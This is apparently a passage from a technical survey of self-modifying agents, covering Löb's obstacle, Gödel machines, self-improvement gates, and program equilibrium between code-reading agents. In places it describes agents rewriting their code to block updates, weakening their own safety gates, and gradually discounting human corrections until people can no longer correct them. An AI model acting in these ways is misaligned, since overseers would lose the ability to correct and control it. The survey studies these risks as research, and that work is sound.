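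The rules are too weak to prove a version of Theorem 3, because they allow an agent to be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Any change of mind would then be an update on something the agent had thought impossible. The paper conjectures that adding further conditions, such as requiring the expected value of a sum to equal the sum of the expected values, would be enough.

Demski has also considered letting the agent replace its prior from time to time with a later, better-informed one. This would help with a predictor who comes back every week, forever, to ask for another $10 because of the *same* coin toss. Ordinary UDT would keep paying, whereas an agent that replaced its prior would eventually accept how the coin landed and stop. But the agent should go on paying according to its older prior, so before the replacement it has a reason to rewrite its code to prevent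 the change. Another participant in the discussion argues that this conflict has no general solution, because an agent can't know in advance which updates are safe. Demski replies that the agent can at least compromise over many similar problems, by paying in some weeks and not in others.

### Proofs for agents that learn

Eisenstat also proved an earlier tiling result for an agent that estimates values by logical induction. At each step the agent takes whichever of two acts it estimates to be better, and its utility is a known function of its whole sequence of acts. Eisenstat showed that, as time goes on, the agent stops expecting to gain from handing its next few steps over to another program.

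The theorem requires that the agent come to value "whatever I do next" as highly as the particular act it then chooses. An environment that computes the agent's next act and punishes it, as `punish_act` would, breaks this condition and gives the agent a reason to change its code.

The theorem is also narrow. Utility depends only on the agent's acts, so the model cannot include a predictor, and an agent of this kind takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent learns to trust itself only over rival programs whose acts it can easily work out in advance, which leaves out most of what the Vingean principle requires. The result also covers only a fixed number of steps. The agent trusts itself for two steps because it expects to trust itself after the first, and so on. Doubts can therefore accumulate over a long plan, which is much the same reason that Wyeth's swimmer stays on the shore.

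A 2026 note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, starts from Theorem 3 instead. It has no named author and doesn't appear to have been refereed, so its proofs should be treated with some caution. But its starting point is easy to check. If Faith in Joint Argmax fails by some amount, that amount doesn't grow in the rest of the proof. So the delivery robot that expected $96 instead of $100 would gain at most $4 by rewriting itself.

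The note then supposes that the agent faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from the payoffs. It uses a learning model by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, in which the agent tests hypotheses that each consist of a recommended option and a promised payoff. The note argues that the agent's average error then shrinks towards zero, and that its average errors about which act is best and what its own procedure will choose do too, provided that its probabilities for these match how often it is right.

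Average error can approach zero even if errors never stop, as long as they become rare enough. A guarantee about the average is therefore weaker than it may sound, because an error can lead the agent to rewrite its code, and the rewrite can remain after the error has passed.

The first version of the argument also needs *branch independence*, which means that the agent's act in one situation is no evidence about its act in another. An example in the note shows what can happen otherwise. In terms of the robot, the payoffs are:

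| | Left in the evening | Right in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| **North in the morning** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **South in the morning** | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Going north is better by 0.1 whichever way the robot turns later. But suppose the robot believes it will turn right if it goes north and left if it goes south. It then values north at 0.2 and south at 0.8, so it goes south. It would prefer to go north and wire itself to turn left, if it could, because it would then expect 0.9. Going south is the kind of mistake that EDT makes when it treats an act as good news.

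The note offers two ways to do without branch independence. One is to restrict the result to situations in which the act the agent actually chooses is best whatever it does in the other situation. The agent can itself check whether this condition holds, but it may settle on a policy that is worse than some policy outside the restriction.

The other is for the agent to commit to exploring. It tries every combination of acts infinitely often, but at a declining rate, so that exploring barely lowers its average payoff. Eventually the robot goes north, turns left, and finds out that this is worth 0.9. It can learn what a rewrite would bring without irreversibly rewriting itself, because Fine-Grained Fairness implies that it can pretend to solder, turn left and get the same result.

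Exploration works only if the agent can repeat the decision and survive its experiments. In repeated counterfactual muggings with a new coin each time, an agent could discover that a policy of paying earns an average of $45 a round. If the mugging happens only once, the agent has nothing to average. An agent that lets the blackmailer's virus go off as an experiment may lose too much to try again. The agent must also keep its commitment to explore even though it currently expects each experiment to be a loss.

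Both approaches still assume Fine-Grained Fairness and Limited Self-Modification, so neither covers the small program that makes its successor defect. They also assume that the agent and its successor assign the same probabilities. If the successor does its own thinking and arrives at its own probabilities, the proof no longer applies, and the note leaves open how the agent could come to trust the successor.

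## Can an agent tell that a new program is better than its own?

In nearly all the cases so far, the agent knew what each program would do and what it would earn. An agent choosing among real programs often won't know this. It can't run every candidate to the end, and it may not be clever enough to predict what one will do. So it could have the right decision theory and still be unable to establish that a rewrite is an improvement.

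### A machine that waits for proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine sets the strictest standard of evidence. One part of the machine does its ordinary work. Another part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its code, its environment and its utility function. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches, but only after finding a proof of a statement like this:

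```
expected utility of switching to the new code now
    >  expected utility of keeping the old code and searching on
```

The second line includes whatever better rewrites the search might still find. Suppose the machine has ten days of work left and earns $100 a day. It finds a program that earns $110 a day but doesn't search for proofs. Switching now is worth $1,100. Suppose the axioms also imply that by tomorrow the search has an even chance of finding a program that earns $150 a day. If it doesn't, the machine can switch to the $110 program then. Waiting is worth $100 + 9 × $130 = $1,270, so if its axioms are consistent, the machine won't find a proof that switching now is better, and it keeps searching.

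If the axioms are true, a machine like this never makes a rewrite that lowers its expected utility, but it is less clear how many rewrites it can make. Some are easy to justify, such as deleting a step that repeats an earlier calculation. A faster proof searcher is harder to justify, because most of its value lies in the later rewrites it will approve. To count on those, the machine has to believe that what the new searcher proves will be true.

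### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that includes ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem, which already caused trouble for the agent choosing between a $5 and a $10 bill, says that if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S. The proof is short:

1. By Gödel's method of self-reference, one can write a sentence L that T proves to be equivalent to "if T proves L, then S".
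2. T proves that if T proves L, then T proves S. This is because a proof of L gives a proof of "if T proves L, then S", and T can also check the proof of L and so prove "T proves L". Together these give S.
3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves S, then S". Combined with step 2, this gives a proof of "if T proves L, then S".
4. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L. T can check this proof as well, so it proves "T proves L".
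5. Steps 3 and 4 together give a proof of S.

Now let S be "0 = 1". If T proved that everything it proves is true, it would prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it would then also prove 0 = 1. So no consistent theory of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed in 2013 how this affects an agent that builds successors. Suppose agent A runs a chemical plant and performs an act only if T proves that doing so leaves the plant safe. A is considering handing the plant over to B, which thinks faster but follows the same rule with the same theory. A can read B's code, so it can prove that B will perform an act *b* only if T proves that *b* is safe. To approve B, A must also prove that if T proves *b* is safe, then *b* is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only for acts that it already proves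 safe.

If B has only three valve settings to choose from, A can look for a proof about each one and hand over the plant if it finds all three proofs. But if A wants B because B will think of acts that A can't, A has no list of acts to check. According to the Vingean principle, this is the case in which an agent needs to be able to trust a successor.

The obstacle remains even if B is no faster than A. A can't approve an exact copy of itself on these grounds either, or even a plan to keep running its own code tomorrow, because its acts tomorrow will also rest on proofs in T. The agent therefore isn't reflectively consistent. This isn't evidence that T is wrong. Given a proof in T that *b* is safe, a mathematician who believes the axioms of T would infer that *b* is safe, but T doesn't contain that inference in general.

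A Gödel machine needs to prove only that the new code is better than the old, which may help a little. If a rewrite provably leads to the same choices sooner, the machine can adopt it without judging whether those choices are good. But a program that searches faster will usually find proofs that the old one would never have reached, and it may act on them, so the comparison again depends on whether those proofs are correct.

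### Three ways round, and what they cost

One solution is to give each agent a slightly stronger theory than its successor's. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axioms "if T₀ proves S, then S" for every sentence S, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, because T₅ assumes that T₄'s proofs are correct. After five handovers, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve any successor on these grounds.

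An agent that starts with T₁₀₀₀ can hand over to a successor a thousand times. An agent whose theory includes all the numbered theories can give its successor any one of them, but the number then falls with each later handover. Each successor can also prove fewer things than its parent, so it may miss a good act because the proof needs an axiom it lacks. It seems strange that self-improvement should have these limits, since people apparently revise their methods of reasoning without them.

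Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe *parametric polymorphism*, which lets parent and successor use the same theory. In a simplified version, the theory includes an unspecified whole number *k*. The agent performs an act only if it can prove that the plant will then stay safe for the next *k* steps. Under a special rule of the theory, if *k* is above 0 and the theory proves a statement about *k*, that statement is also true of *k* − 1.

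Suppose A has checked that the plant is safe during the handover, which takes one step. If *k* is 0, A has nothing more to show. Otherwise, B will act only on a proof that the plant stays safe for *k* steps after the handover. From the existence of such a proof, the special rule lets A conclude that the plant will stay safe for *k* − 1 steps after the handover. Counting the handover, the plant stays safe for *k* steps from now, which is what A needed to prove, so A approves B. B can approve its own successor in the same way, and the theory never gets weaker.

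Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because when the theory proves a statement about *k*, the rule infers only the same statement about *k* − 1, not the original. The rule is also sound, by induction on *k*. It doesn't apply when *k* is 0, so whatever the theory proves is true of 0. The rule is therefore correct when *k* is 1, so whatever the theory proves is also true of 1, and the same step works for each later value of *k*.

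Someone outside the system can conclude from this argument that the plant will be safe for any number of steps, but the agent can't prove this in its own theory. The method also suits some goals better than others. "Nothing explodes for *k* steps" is trivially true when *k* is 0, but "the bridge is finished within *k* steps" is false when *k* is 0 unless the bridge is already finished, so an agent that has to finish a bridge can't use the argument in this form.

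The remaining option, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed, is to act on high probabilities instead of proofs. An agent might approve a successor because it is 99% confident that the successor's conclusions are right, without needing a proof that its own reasoning is sound. But the risk of error can accumulate over successive handovers. If each of a hundred handovers has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that all of them go well is only about 37%. The agent could insist that each successor halve the risk its parent took, which would keep the total below 2%, but later agents would then need to be so close to certain that they could approve few rewrites.

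Using probabilities doesn't remove self-reference either. Consider the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below one half", and suppose the agent knows its own probabilities exactly. If it gives the sentence a probability below one half, it is also sure that the sentence is true. If it doesn't, it is sure that the sentence is false. Either way it contradicts itself. The known remedy, which no real machine could compute, lets the agent know its probabilities only to within a tiny margin. Demski and colleagues also avoid proofs, but they assume Faith in Joint Argmax.

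### Why no test accepts exactly the improvements

In most systems that improve themselves today, one program proposes a change, and an automatic gate, such as a set of tests or a second model acting as reviewer, accepts or rejects it without looking for a proof. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call such a gate *sound* if it accepts only improvements and *complete* if it never rejects one. They prove that no gate that always reaches a verdict can be both.

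Their proof uses a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Let the old program be one that outputs 0, and take any gate at all. Here is a candidate on which that gate will fail:

```python
def candidate():
    if gate(OLD_CODE, CANDIDATE_CODE):
        return 0     # accepted
    return 1         # rejected
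```

`CANDIDATE_CODE` is the candidate's own text. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs, guarantees that a program can contain a description of itself in this way. The gate always reaches a verdict, so the candidate always stops, and there are two possibilities:

| Verdict | Old score | Candidate's score | What the gate did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | 0 | 0 | Accepted a change that wasn't an improvement |
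| **Reject** | 0 | 1 | Rejected an improvement |

The candidate is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. It works like `punish_act`, the environment that rewards an agent for doing the opposite of what program P would do, except that the trap is in the program under review rather than in the environment. The argument also works for other measures of quality, such as average reward, as long as the score depends only on what a program does and not all programs score the same.

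The theorem still applies if the gate tosses coins, so that the candidate can't know its verdict, and is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. A program can run through every possible sequence of tosses, work out the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept whenever this is at least one half. This program would be a perfect gate without any randomness, which the theorem rules out.

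Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for anyone to build the bad candidate on purpose, but the candidate still exists. A proposer can also learn how a secret gate behaves by seeing which changes it accepts and rejects.

Asking only for a program that picks one improvement from a list of proposals, if there is any, doesn't help either. Suppose the list contains one new candidate, followed by endless copies of the old program. The candidate outputs 0 if the searching program picks it and 1 if it doesn't. If the searching program picks the candidate, the candidate is no better than the old program. If it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

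A gate is trivially sound if it rejects every new program and trivially complete if it accepts every one. The Gödel machine's gate is sound as long as its axioms are, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many improvements. Suppose, for example, that the old program looks for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes and outputs 1 if it finds one, while the new program outputs 1 without searching. The new program is an improvement if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture. A machine that can't prove the conjecture can't approve the rewrite, even if the conjecture is true.

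Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the first part of the theorem is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which says that no program can correctly answer a nontrivial question about what programs do for every program. The theorem is also a worst-case result. A gate could be wrong about a few peculiar programs and right about every candidate it actually checks, and an agent that wants to improve itself has no obvious reason to write a program that undermines its own gate. But a search process that keeps whatever passes the gate will tend to find the gate's mistakes, even if no one intends it to. The theorem also covers only automatic gates, not ones that consult a person.

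### A measured score that rises while the true score falls

Perfect gates become possible again when running time and the number of proposals are limited. Suppose a program succeeds only if it outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps, and the gate checks a fixed number of proposals, each of which must also arrive within a time limit. The gate can then run every candidate up to the step limit and accept one that scores higher than the old program. It always finishes, never accepts a program with a lower measured score, and never misses a higher-scoring one on its list.

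The trick candidate no longer works, because it has to run the gate inside itself. The gate runs every candidate for the full time limit, so it takes longer than the limit, and the trick candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

These guarantees are about the measured score, though, and the true score may go the other way. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of programs to show this. With six tasks, it goes as follows. Each program solves some tasks quickly, solves others correctly but too slowly for the test, and fails the rest:

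| Program | Solved fast | Solved slowly | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **After one update** | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **After two** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **After three** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one task and ruins another. The gate accepts all three, and half of the original program's abilities are lost. This happens even though nobody has tried to fool the gate and no program refers to itself.

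A longer time limit would reveal the loss at once, so Moser and colleagues suggest using a short limit for everyday decisions and running a longer test now and then. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

A program's score can also be accurate and still be a poor guide to what the program will become. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own code. They report that a version's score on coding tasks can differ from its potential for further self-improvement. Earlier systems of this kind preferred to build on the versions with the best benchmark scores, assuming these would also produce the best descendants. For an agent choosing a successor that will choose its own successors, the potential for self-improvement may matter more than the score.

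### Small errors that grow

Everitt and colleagues proved that self-modification does not harm an agent that values the future realistically and chooses perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model to study four kinds of slightly imperfect agent. The first makes choices slightly worse than the best available, the second has a slightly wrong utility function, the third has slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, and the fourth discounts the future too steeply.

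Only the flaw in choosing lets the damage grow with time. In the model, each step is worth between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor γ. The agent may make a choice whose expected value is up to ε below the best. If a rewrite causes a loss of δ from step *t* onwards, then at step 1 the agent counts this as only γ^(*t*−1) × δ. It can therefore accept any rewrite for which

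```
loss from step t onwards  ≤  ε / γ^(t−1)
```

up to the point where it has lost everything, which is 1/(1 − γ). Suppose ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, so that a perfect future is worth 10 from any step onwards. The most the agent can lose then grows like this:

| Counting from step | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 | 10 (everything) |

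Tětek and colleagues describe an agent that performs almost exactly this badly. At every step, it hands over to the next program in a series. With the numbers above, the first 44 programs take the good act, worth 1, and every later program takes the bad act, worth 0. Measured from the first step, the loss is only 0.097, which is within the permitted error.

Steeper discounting brings the collapse forward. If γ is 0.5, the agent can be useless from the sixth step.

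The other three flaws cause a loss that doesn't grow. Suppose the agent's utility function is wrong by at most 0.01. One act is really worth 1 and another 0.98, but the agent values both at 0.99 and always takes the worse one. It loses 0.02 at every step, or 0.2 in total when γ is 0.9. Its successors will make the same mistake, but a perfect optimizer has no reason to build a successor that makes a bigger mistake by the optimizer's own standard. If instead no probability in the agent's beliefs is wrong by more than 0.01, its loss is at most about 1.65 from any step onwards. An agent with several flaws can have a loss that grows exponentially if one of them is imperfect choice.

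The agent loses very little by its own discounted standard. The collapse is worrying if its designers care about the distant future and included the discount only to make the calculations manageable. That may well be common, since looking far ahead takes a lot of computation.

The comparison also slightly favours agents that can't modify themselves. A fixed program could also work for 44 steps and then stop. Tětek and colleagues assume that an agent that keeps its decision procedure also keeps its errors below ε at every later step, when it reassesses the future. An agent that can rewrite itself has this guarantee only at the beginning. This difference in treatment seems fair if the errors come from a method that stays the same, such as rounding or a limited search, but not if the fixed program was bad to begin with.

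The bound describes the worst case. A real agent's errors might be random, in which case some would cancel out. An agent that knew it made mistakes might also be more reluctant to rewrite itself, though Tětek and colleagues point out that its reasoning about them would be subject to the same errors.

### Better on the evidence, worse at learning

The agent can also judge a rewrite correctly on the evidence it has and still go wrong. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study an agent that learns to predict labels from examples and can change how it learns. Like a Gödel machine, it makes a change only after proving that the change raises its utility. But it calculates only its immediate utility, from the limited data it has, so the proof doesn't show how well it will predict new cases.

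In one of their examples, the agent sorts points on a line into two kinds by fitting a curve and checking whether it is above or below zero at each point. The agent may use a more complicated curve whenever this raises its utility. A polynomial of degree *d* can fit any labels on *d* + 1 points. Suppose the agent has 20 examples whose labels came from tossing a coin. A polynomial of degree 19 can get all 20 right, so the new program looks perfect on the agent's evidence, but it still has only a 50% chance of being right on the next example.

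Statisticians measure this kind of flexibility by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points for which a set of prediction rules can produce every possible labelling. For polynomials of degree *d*, it is *d* + 1. The paper's main theorem concerns the set of all rules that the agent could reach by modifying itself. Some fixed number of examples is enough for reliable learning, whatever process produced the data, if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension.

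Limiting each program's capacity separately does not prevent overfitting. A program that can use only one fixed rule has a VC dimension of 0, but if the agent can switch to any such program, the programs together can fit any data, so the agent can overfit through its choice of program.

Wang and colleagues call the conflict between raising utility now and staying able to learn the *utility-learning tension*. They propose that a change must pass two gates. First, the agent must set aside validation examples that it doesn't train on, and the new program's error rate on them must be lower than the current program's by at least 2*e* + τ. Here *e* is the most that chance is likely to shift a measured error rate, and τ is the real improvement required. Second, the new program's rules must belong to a family with a limited VC dimension, which the designers choose before seeing the validation examples.

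The margin includes *e* twice because the measured error rate might be too high for the old program and too low for the new one. If *e* is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, the measured error rate has to fall by at least 5 points for a change to be accepted. The true error rate then falls by at least 1 point with each accepted change. An agent that starts with an error rate of 30%, in a family whose best rule has an error rate of 10%, can therefore make at most 20 changes. However, the gates reject many real improvements, including most of those of only 2 or 3 points, so they are not an exception to the theorem of Moser and colleagues.

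An agent that crosses the boundary loses a guarantee but won't necessarily perform badly. Wang and colleagues accept that large neural networks often predict well even when worst-case theory gives no reason to expect it. Their proof that an agent will cross the boundary assumes a utility function that rewards flexibility for its own sake. Without that reward, the agent may or may not cross it. The results also require examples drawn independently from a source that never changes, so they don't cover predictors, rivals or anyone else who responds to the agent's new code.

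The safeguard also works only if the agent can't weaken it. An agent that gains utility from changes the gates would reject has a reason to change the gates. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem, but they suggest fixing the gates permanently, having someone outside the agent enforce them, or requiring every change to the gates to certify that the limit still holds. The last option could well run into the Löbian obstacle again if the old gate has to prove that an equally powerful new gate will issue only correct certificates.

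Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) also describe a related danger in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. A learner that adjusts itself in response to both task rewards and human corrections might gradually give less weight to the corrections. Its work may stay just as good or even improve, so tests of its present behaviour will find nothing wrong. But the same correction will change it less and less, and if this change later proves to be a mistake, people may no longer be able to correct it.

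## How should code be chosen when other agents read it?

An agent examines a new program to learn how well it will work, but other agents may read the same program for their own purposes and act on what they find. In most of the earlier cases, these readers followed fixed rules. The predictor in Newcomb's problem, for example, fills box B for one-boxers, and her own payoff is not part of the analysis. However, a reader may also have goals, and may run code that someone chose carefully. The essay *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues that a predictor who reacts to what an agent *would* have done is another player in a game. The agent then has to choose its code while the other player is also choosing.

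### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives the standard model. Each player writes a program and hands it in. A computer runs all the programs, and each of them can also open the others as text files and compare them. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector, whose victim gets 0. Suppose both players hand in this program:

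```python
def same_text(my_text, other_text):
    if other_text == my_text:
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

The texts match, so both programs cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the other program defects, and that player gets at most 1. So neither player can gain by changing programs while the other player's program stays the same. Tennenholtz calls a set of programs with this property a *program equilibrium*.

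The players meet only once, and they don't have to resemble each other or accept any unusual decision theory. A CDT player who expects the other to hand in `same_text` will hand it in too, because her text *causes* the other program to cooperate. EDT and LDT players would make the same choice.

Tennenholtz also proves that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome that the players could reach by their (possibly random) choices, as long as it gives each player at least her *threat point*, the lowest payoff that the others can hold her to. In this dilemma the threat point is 1, since the other player can always defect. To produce such an outcome, the players all hand in the same text, which assigns each of them a part and punishes anybody whose text is different.

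Some of these outcomes are lopsided. The shared text might make Ann's program always cooperate and Bob's cooperate 60% of the time. Ann then gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, and Bob gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. But Ann would get at most 1 by submitting a different program. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. The theorem identifies the outcomes that programs can enforce, but it doesn't predict which one the players will reach.

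### One character too many

If Ann adds a comment to her copy of `same_text`, Bob's program will defect against it, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. The comment doesn't change how her program plays. `same_text` penalises programs for how their code is written, regardless of what it does, much as the city penalised robots that ran C++.

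In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A player could extend her program with a list of other acceptable texts. But LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues object in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that any two programs would then cooperate only if their programmers had anticipated each other.

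It seems more sensible to look at what the other program does. A program could run its opponent and copy the result. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever reaches a decision.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues avoid the regress by having the program search for proofs about its opponent instead of running it. Their *FairBot* cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

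Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate, each having proved that the other will. This isn't obvious, since both might seem just as likely to defect for lack of a proof. Suppose that two players have written FairBot independently, in different languages. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

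1. If A has a proof, the second program finds it and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B has a proof, A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each. So if "A and B" has a proof, then A and B are both true.
3. Peano arithmetic can prove the conclusion of step 2, because it follows from the text of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, which earlier kept an agent from approving its own successor, Peano arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".
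5. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but defects by default. A program with the opposite rule defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two such programs defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The proof is the same five steps with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

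The argument does not depend on how the programs are worded. It can hold even if they use different axioms, provided that both sets of axioms can prove the necessary steps. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same argument to show that a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium.

FairBot does have a weakness, which is that it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues improve on it with *PrudentBot*, which cooperates only if it can prove two things: that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. For the second proof it needs one more axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot, for instance, defects against a constant defector only because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates, and Peano arithmetic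 can't rule out such a proof without ruling out its own inconsistency. These are the payoffs to the program named on the left:

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Among these four, PrudentBot does at least as well as any rival in every column. It defects against the constant cooperator, which may seem unfair. Barasz and colleagues defend this with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold could help the virus by going out and infecting her friends, and the virus could harm her by mutating and putting her in hospital. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody thinks she owes it cooperation in return.

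No program, including PrudentBot, is best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe a TrollBot that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with a constant defector. A program can therefore get TrollBot to cooperate only by letting the defector exploit it. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone will encounter a TrollBot in practice, but they have no formal way to rule it out.

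As described, these programs would have to search through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues say that a FairBot that checks only proofs up to a certain length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. The search could still take impossibly long. They warn that it is artificial to assume perfectly reliable access to the other program's source code, and they draw no direct conclusions about people, companies or governments.

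### Cooperation by simulation

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returns to the idea of running the other program, and stops the regress with a little randomness. His program occasionally cooperates without looking:

```python
def grounded_fair_bot(other):
    if random() < 0.05:
        return "cooperate"
    return other(grounded_fair_bot)
```

When two of these programs meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first, and so on. Each call has a 5% chance of stopping the chain, so the chain is certain to end, after 20 calls on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that called it copies this, and so does each earlier caller, back to the first.

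The drawback is that the program sometimes cooperates with a defector. Against an opponent that always defects, it gets 0.95 on average instead of 1, and the defector gets 1.1, which is still less than the 2 it would get by always cooperating. More generally, an opponent that cooperates with probability *p* gets 1.1 + 0.9*p* on average, so it does best by always cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperation is stable as long as the chance of cooperating blindly is below one half.

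If Ann submits FairBot and Bob submits the simulating program, they can still cooperate. If there is a proof that Bob's program cooperates with Ann's, FairBot finds it and cooperates. Bob's program either cooperates without checking or copies FairBot's move, so it cooperates too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) studies whether different cooperative programs can work together, which matters because the players may never have agreed on a method.

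Simulation is easier to carry out than a search for proofs, but it can't enforce every outcome that `same_text` can. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* extends Oesterheld's approach to a much wider range of outcomes. It also shows that programs that rely on simulation can't reach the full range in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of randomness, such as a coin toss they can all see.

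### Choosing a text without seeing the other one

The programs read each other only after their authors have written them. Suppose Ann is choosing between FairBot and a constant defector. She thinks Bob will hand in FairBot with probability *f*, a constant cooperator with probability *c*, and otherwise a constant defector. Compared with the constant defector, FairBot gains her one point in the first case, loses her one in the second, and makes no difference in the third. So if she follows CDT, she hands in FairBot whenever *f* is greater than *c*.

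If Ann and Bob are exact copies, EDT and LDT let her choose FairBot without making the estimate, for the same reason that they let copies cooperate. Under all of the theories, though, she should consider who will read her code when she chooses it. Even *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, an essay hostile to FDT, allows that something like FDT may describe the dispositions one would want to have.

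In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But when they have to divide something, the outcome depends heavily on whose code is fixed first.

### Eight for one player and one for the other

Soares and Fallenstein used Slepnev's number game to show a good predictor losing to a bad one. In a slightly stricter version, each player names a dollar amount and receives it if the total is below $10, and nothing otherwise.

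A *best responder* works out what the other player will name and then names the largest number that fits. It seems hard to improve on this. But a player who knows that she faces a best responder can name 8, and the best responder will name 1, because $1 is better than nothing. (She has no reason to try 9. The best responder would then get nothing whatever it named, so it might as well spoil the deal.)

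These are the payoffs to the program on the left:

| | Other always names 8 | Other always names 4 | Other is a best responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always names 8** | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| **Always names 4** | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Best responder** | 1 | 5 | Needs a further rule |

The best responder does better than its rivals against each fixed number, but it loses because others can see that it will adapt to them. If Bob hadn't known what kind of program Ann was running, he might have named 4 and left her 5.

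Ann could instead write a stubborn program, which names 4 if the other player's number leaves room for that and otherwise names 9, so that nobody gets anything. If Bob reads this program before he chooses, he will name 5, and Ann will get $4 instead of $1. But if Bob has already handed in a program that always names 8, the stubborn program gets her nothing, while the best responder would have got her $1. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *p* that Bob will read her code first, and that otherwise he is fixed on 8. Then the stubborn program earns her an average of $4*p*, and the best responder earns her $1. She should choose the stubborn program if *p* is above a quarter.

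The same is true of Counterfactual Blackmail, where refusing works only because the blackmailer reads the code first. If the blackmailer had already given the virus to a machine that would release it regardless of the agent's code, a program that pays would do better.

### Commitment races

Each player therefore wants to be the one whose code is already fixed when the other starts reading. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and all understand this. He describes them as bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and as cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried enough about their reputation. So each has a reason to commit before it learns of the other's commitment.

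Kokotajlo says that the order in which agents commit depends on what each has learned about the other when it commits, so "before" need not refer to clock time. Suppose Ann's program settles on naming 8 today without taking Bob into account, and Bob's program was running last year but postpones its choice until it has worked out what Ann's will do. Ann's program has moved first in this sense.

This gives agents a reason to commit themselves while they still know very little. But two agents may each commit without knowing about the other's commitment and lock in an outcome that is terrible for both, like two drivers in a game of chicken who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. In Kokotajlo's main example, this happens even without greed: two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently, so they go to war when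 they meet.

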